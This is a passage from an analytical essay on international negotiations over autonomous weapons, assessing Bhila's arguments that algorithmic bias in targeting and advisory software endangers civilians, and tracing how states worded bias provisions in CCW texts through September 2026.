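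More African states joined the call in November 2025 and March 2026. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that support rose from over 40 states to over 70 during the week of the March session. Bhila regards this kind of collective political support as the most that regional groups can offer, and here it helped nearly double the number of governments asking for negotiations.

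The question then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. No African state was among the seven. Midway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

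In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the proposal shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. On Friday the closed meeting discussed a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2am on Saturday the text still read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By 3:30 both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

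This leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states gave themselves until 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Her view has some basis, because the GGE's old task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and states have now agreed to produce the instrument itself. But any party can still refuse to make it binding or to adopt it at all.

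The outcome counts against Bhila's claim that consensus yields more effective rules. Delegations had spent three years on the detailed work he values, and more than 70 states thought the result good enough to negotiate from. In the final hours, though, expertise mattered less than willingness to refuse. The Russian delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Bhila's interviewees also lacked instructions from their capitals, but a small state in that position usually stays silent, while Russia was able to block consensus.

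A narrower version of his view may still be right. Consensus talks may be a good way to write rules even if they are a bad way to adopt them. If so, the treaty's supporters could take the text to another forum, as states did when they concluded bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If Bhila thinks consensus rules are more effective because the militarised states have accepted them, a treaty made elsewhere would lose that advantage. But those states have not accepted binding rules on autonomous weapons in the CCW either, so for now supporters would give up only the hope that they might do so by 2028.

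## Why he wants algorithmic bias at the top of the agenda

Bhila thinks the instrument, whatever form it takes, will do little for the people most at risk unless it deals with algorithmic bias. He made this argument in 2024 about weapons that select people as targets, leaving aside those that attack only military objects. He took no position there on whether autonomous weapons are lawful or ethical.

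An autonomous weapon has to sort people into threats and non-threats using sensor data. Its accuracy depends on the data and assumptions of its developers, most of whom work in the United States, China, the European Union and a few other places. Armies may use the weapon in a society the developers hardly know. Bhila expects the errors to affect mainly people unlike those the developers had in mind. Many of these people live in states that are absent from the GGE or rarely speak there, so their governments are badly placed to demand rules against a danger that the developers have little reason to fear.

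### Three kinds of bias

Bhila takes his three kinds of bias from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article on computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from unequal institutions and attitudes in society. Technical bias comes from the limits of the system's design. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting it wasn't designed for.

One of Bhila's examples is *mukororo*, which means "son" in Ndau, a language spoken in Zimbabwe. Google Translate treated the word as Shona, the country's dominant language, and translated it as "thief". The translation was wrong even in Shona, where the word for thief is *gororo*.

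Bhila uses the example to show what can happen to a language that is barely present in the data. He doesn't assign it to one of his three kinds of bias, but it could involve all of them. Because Shona is dominant, developers can find far more Shona text than Ndau text, which is preexisting bias. It would be technical bias if the program forces an unknown word into the closest language it supports. Emergent bias would follow if an army used this everyday translation tool to listen for suspects in a Ndau-speaking village, where the tool would translate a parent's call for a son as talk about a thief.

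That last step is hypothetical, but Bhila also gives a real case. In 2017 Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" from Arabic into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The case shows that a translation error can have serious consequences when security forces rely on it. But a single error could happen in any language, so proving bias would require evidence that the program made such errors more often in Arabic than in other languages.

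### How much the evidence supports

Bhila has evidence of such patterns, but most of it comes from civilian technology. He cites a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Because the programs were classifying gender, these rates don't measure how often a weapon would mistake a civilian for a fighter.

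A 2019 study by the US standards institute NIST is closer to the military problem. It tested programs that match faces to identities, and Ukraine has used Clearview AI's face recognition to identify enemy soldiers. The programs made more false matches for people from East and West Africa and East Asia, but Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. This supports Bhila's claim that it matters where developers build a system. He goes too far in writing that AI "largely misidentified" these groups, since a higher error rate does not mean that most matches were wrong.

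Bhila's main battlefield example is a French air strike in Mali in 2021. According to the investigation he cites, the strike killed people at a wedding after a Reaper drone supplied wrong information, though France maintained that it had hit fighters. Bhila blames reliance on AI, but he gives no evidence that an algorithm chose the target, and he acknowledges that a human was involved in the decision. If the investigation is right, the case mainly shows that foreign soldiers can misread a local gathering. They might build the same mistake into software, but Bhila would still need to show that the software would make it more often than soldiers do.

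He also imagines young men in an African community who wrestle and shout insults for fun. He thinks a weapon that was not designed to account for their language and culture would be extremely likely to misclassify them as combatants. That could happen, but he has no test of any such weapon to show that it is extremely likely.

Newer research makes the mechanism more plausible but does not measure it. In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) summarised a study for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, based on expert interviews and a workshop. They describe two ways bias could harm civilians. First, a system may mistake harmless people for threats. If its developers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, for example, it may flag migrant workers, who often use them. Second, a system may fail to detect civilians. Software that estimates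 how many civilians are near a target may miss people in wheelchairs if its training data includes few of them.

Neither example depends on skin colour. Bruun and Bo expect bias by age, disability, class, language and culture as well as by race and gender, which fits Bhila's Ndau example better than his face-recognition figures do. They also point out that to make the data more representative, developers have to collect more information about local people, which can mean more surveillance and less privacy. Ndau speakers might reasonably not want a foreign army to record their conversations to improve how its software processes their language.

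### Whether bias outranks the other dangers

Bhila argues that bias poses a greater challenge than the spread of autonomous weapons, incidental civilian deaths or the risk that terrorists will acquire such weapons. He reasons that correcting a discriminatory algorithm takes longer than apologising for an occasional mistake. He cites Google's photo software, which labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Years later, Google still had no satisfactory solution.

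The comparison is poor because an apology corrects nothing. If problems are ranked by how hard they are to undo, the spread of weapons belongs at least as high as bias, since nobody can recall a design that armed groups have already copied. Google also stopped the offensive labels by removing the word "gorilla" from the software, long before it could fix the underlying fault. An army could likewise withdraw a biased weapon at once if it noticed the bias and cared. And bias is dangerous largely because it may get civilians killed, so it makes little sense to rank it above civilian deaths. Bhila offers no measure of harm that would settle the ranking.

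Bhila comes close to a better argument, which is that a tired soldier's mistake may happen once, but a software fault is present in every copy of a weapon and may make them all hit the same group each time. His wording sometimes suggests this, as when he calls bias a challenge to the developers' "justifications" for using the weapons. A common justification is that the weapons will spare civilians. Russia's delegate still argued in September 2026 that they could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. An army can explain one bad strike as an accident, but if its weapons keep hitting the same ethnic group, the claim that they spare civilians becomes much harder to defend. This argument supports giving bias a prominent place in the talks, though not necessarily first place.

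Putting algorithmic bias first also carries a risk for those who want a ban. If the main complaint is that a weapon treats groups unequally, a developer can answer it by making the weapon's error rates equal across groups. A developer can't answer the G15's argument for human control this way.

### Software that advises commanders

In their article for the ICRC's blog, Bode and Bhila discussed how the three kinds of bias apply to software that advises commanders. They think a commander's ability to reject a biased recommendation is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

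Bias can enter such software before any commander sees it. Developers might label devout Muslims as extremists. The software may also be worse at recognising people or situations that are rare in its data, and armies often lack suitable data because battles are chaotic and differ from one another. Commanders then tend to trust the output because it comes from a machine (automation bias). If the software repeatedly flags people of a certain appearance from one neighbourhood and nobody corrects it, it may start treating everyone there who fits the description as a threat. Unless reviewers catch the error afterwards, the biased output becomes data for later decisions. Bode and Bhila also cite research suggesting that people can pick up a system's bias and keep it after they stop using the system.

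The article's most useful addition to Bhila's argument is that a human decision at the end does not by itself remove bias. For advisory software, Bruun and Bo recommend several layers of checking. Because the user of an autonomous weapon may be unable to check a target once the weapon is active, Bruun and Bo would limit its use in advance to situations where bias could do little harm, such as an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians.

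Bode and Bhila write that international humanitarian law clearly prohibits adverse distinction, which means applying the law's protections unequally because of race, sex, religion or a similar characteristic. They add that bias can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. Bruun and Bo agree that the prohibition covers people in an army's power, such as prisoners, but think it is less clear whether it covers the choice of targets. They rely more on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which they argue means all groups of civilians. That is the safer legal argument, since nobody disputes that this duty applies to attacks.

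Bhila's 2025 "kill cloud" article widened the subject again. He writes that a "kill cloud" of networked technology is fast replacing the "kill chain", the steps by which people analyse data, interpret it and decide to attack. He says this encourages violence against distant populations and experiments on human lives. The article is a conference report and develops his thinking more than his evidence, but one passage helps his claim that bias is slow to correct. In that passage, excerpted in IMI's *Kill Cloud* (2025), a notice by a German group critical of militarisation, he argues that war relies on secrecy and classified data, and that with more automation this secrecy contributes to impunity. If the data is secret, outsiders can hardly discover that it is biased, let alone have it corrected.

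### What 73 documents show about the GGE

To find out how states had treated bias, Bhila read 73 working papers, submissions and proposals to the GGE from 2017 to 2023. He compared them with states' spoken statements and the reports from the sessions. He concluded that highly militarised states almost always left out racial, ethnic and gender bias and wrote instead about dangers such as proliferation, loss of control and terrorists. Other states raised bias repeatedly, but the reports barely reflected it.

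Bhila quotes many of the relevant passages but does not say how many of the 73 documents mention bias, so readers cannot tell how common the concern was. The passages also use "bias" in different senses. In 2021 the Holy See warned that a self-learning weapon might misidentify targets because of some unidentified bias, which could mean any systematic error. Pakistan wrote of "data bias" in 2023. Palestine warned in a proposal that same year that profiling people as targets would probably entrench discrimination, which is much closer to Bhila's concern.

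The sharpest dispute over wording began in 2019. According to the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta, a draft of that year's report included a paragraph on how autonomous weapons could worsen racial and gender discrimination. No state objected to it in the meeting, but it was missing from the version that delegations received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, without success. The final report left out the discrimination and mentioned only possible bias in data sets, as a matter that needed clarification. Chengeta doesn't say who removed the paragraph, so his account is weak evidence against any particular state.

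The coalition that became the G15 raised the social side of algorithmic bias again. Its ten members wrote in a 2021 joint paper that "weapon systems are not neutral" and that data sets could amplify gender and racial bias. Some of them turned this into an obligation in Draft Protocol VI, which would require each party to ensure that its weapons did not rely on data sets that can perpetuate or amplify social biases.

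This clause is both too strict and too narrow. Almost any large collection of data about people *can* perpetuate a bias, and Bruun and Bo consider it nearly impossible to eliminate all bias from a military system. Read literally, the clause would therefore rule out most weapons trained on such data. Yet it covers only data sets, while Bhila wants regulation to also cover bias from a system's design and from its use in a new setting.

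The next attempt came on 17 May 2023, when the GGE discussed a draft that mentioned automation bias and "unintended bias" in passing. The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. Canada wanted to add ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them, and Mexico wanted states to prevent bias, not just mitigate it. The next day's draft still left out race. In the final report, states encouraged only measures to "reduce" automation bias and unintended bias.

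Bode and Bhila concede that there may be a technical reason for the word "unintended". Every AI system gives some features more weight than others, and engineers may call this bias even when it is deliberate and harmless. But Bode and Bhila object that the word hides the political problem that some groups suffer more than others. Naming the groups would also help testers know whose error rates to compare. But no list is complete, and the one the Philippines proposed would have left out both the Ndau speaker and the migrant worker with a prepaid phone card.

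### Who raised bias and who did not

Bhila attributes the weak wording partly to the dominance of militarised states and partly to the absence of African and Caribbean ones. In the CARICOM declaration of September 2023, Caribbean states wrote that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination by race, ethnicity, religion, gender, age or other status. This supports him, since the states missing from the GGE readily used the language it had left out. But they did not need Russia or the United States to agree, so the declaration cannot show whether the result in Geneva would have changed if Caribbean states had been there.

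His criticism of "Western philosophy of science" fits the record less well. Canada objected in 2019 and again in 2023. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg joined Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand in a paper that called for weapons rules to consider how to avoid data bias. Canada had also co-sponsored the 2022 paper by the United States and its allies that Bhila cites to show which risks militarised states prefer to discuss, so a government can evidently share the American approach in general and still want stronger wording on bias.

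### The text of September 2026

The wording grew somewhat stronger after 2023. Under the 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "should" try to "prevent and mitigate" unintended bias, including bias in data sets, "as much as possible". A separate paragraph recommended the same for automation bias. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the earlier wording had been "detect, correct or mitigate". The draft thus included Mexico's "prevent" but kept "mitigate", the weaker verb Mexico had wanted to replace. It did not mention race or gender, and it created no duty.

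Some critics distrusted the new vocabulary. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) warned that terms such as "bias mitigation" might not fit established standards in humanitarian and human rights law. Some observers at the chair's online consultation in January 2026 wanted a stronger link between algorithmic bias and humanitarian law, especially the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

The United States proposed such a link in September, for its own reasons. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, the US delegate complained that the bias paragraphs had no connection to humanitarian law. The United States wanted to limit the first paragraph to bias that might increase the risk of a weapon attacking civilians or civilian objects. It also wanted to delete "as much as possible" and "prevent",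 saying that "prevent" duplicated "mitigate". Its version would have tied bias to a concrete harm but left out wounded and surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects.

Other militarised states were more accommodating. India supported both paragraphs and called their concepts very important. Türkiye had no difficulty with them because they were only recommendations, though it did not want them to discourage AI that can withstand jamming. In its opening statement that morning, Russia objected to several neighbouring paragraphs but not to these two. The Philippines, which had asked in 2023 for race and gender to be included, called the June version of the text balanced and did not renew the request in its statement.

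Campaigners asked states to keep the paragraphs as a minimum. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, listed the references to preventing and mitigating bias among the elements to preserve. Stop Killer Robots argued in the debate that the response to algorithmic bias must include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would remove most of the danger Bhila describes, but software might still misjudge a building from the behaviour of the people around it.

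On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and listed its main changes, none of which concerned bias. According to the United Nations, Armenia welcomed the safeguards on bias that day, and Canada said it could accept the text as it stood. States adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript. The recommendations on bias probably survived, but their exact wording is unclear from the accounts of these last days.

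Before the adoption, Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations. If other states take the same view, a government in the region where an army uses such a weapon will have to take that army's word that it has tested the weapon for bias.
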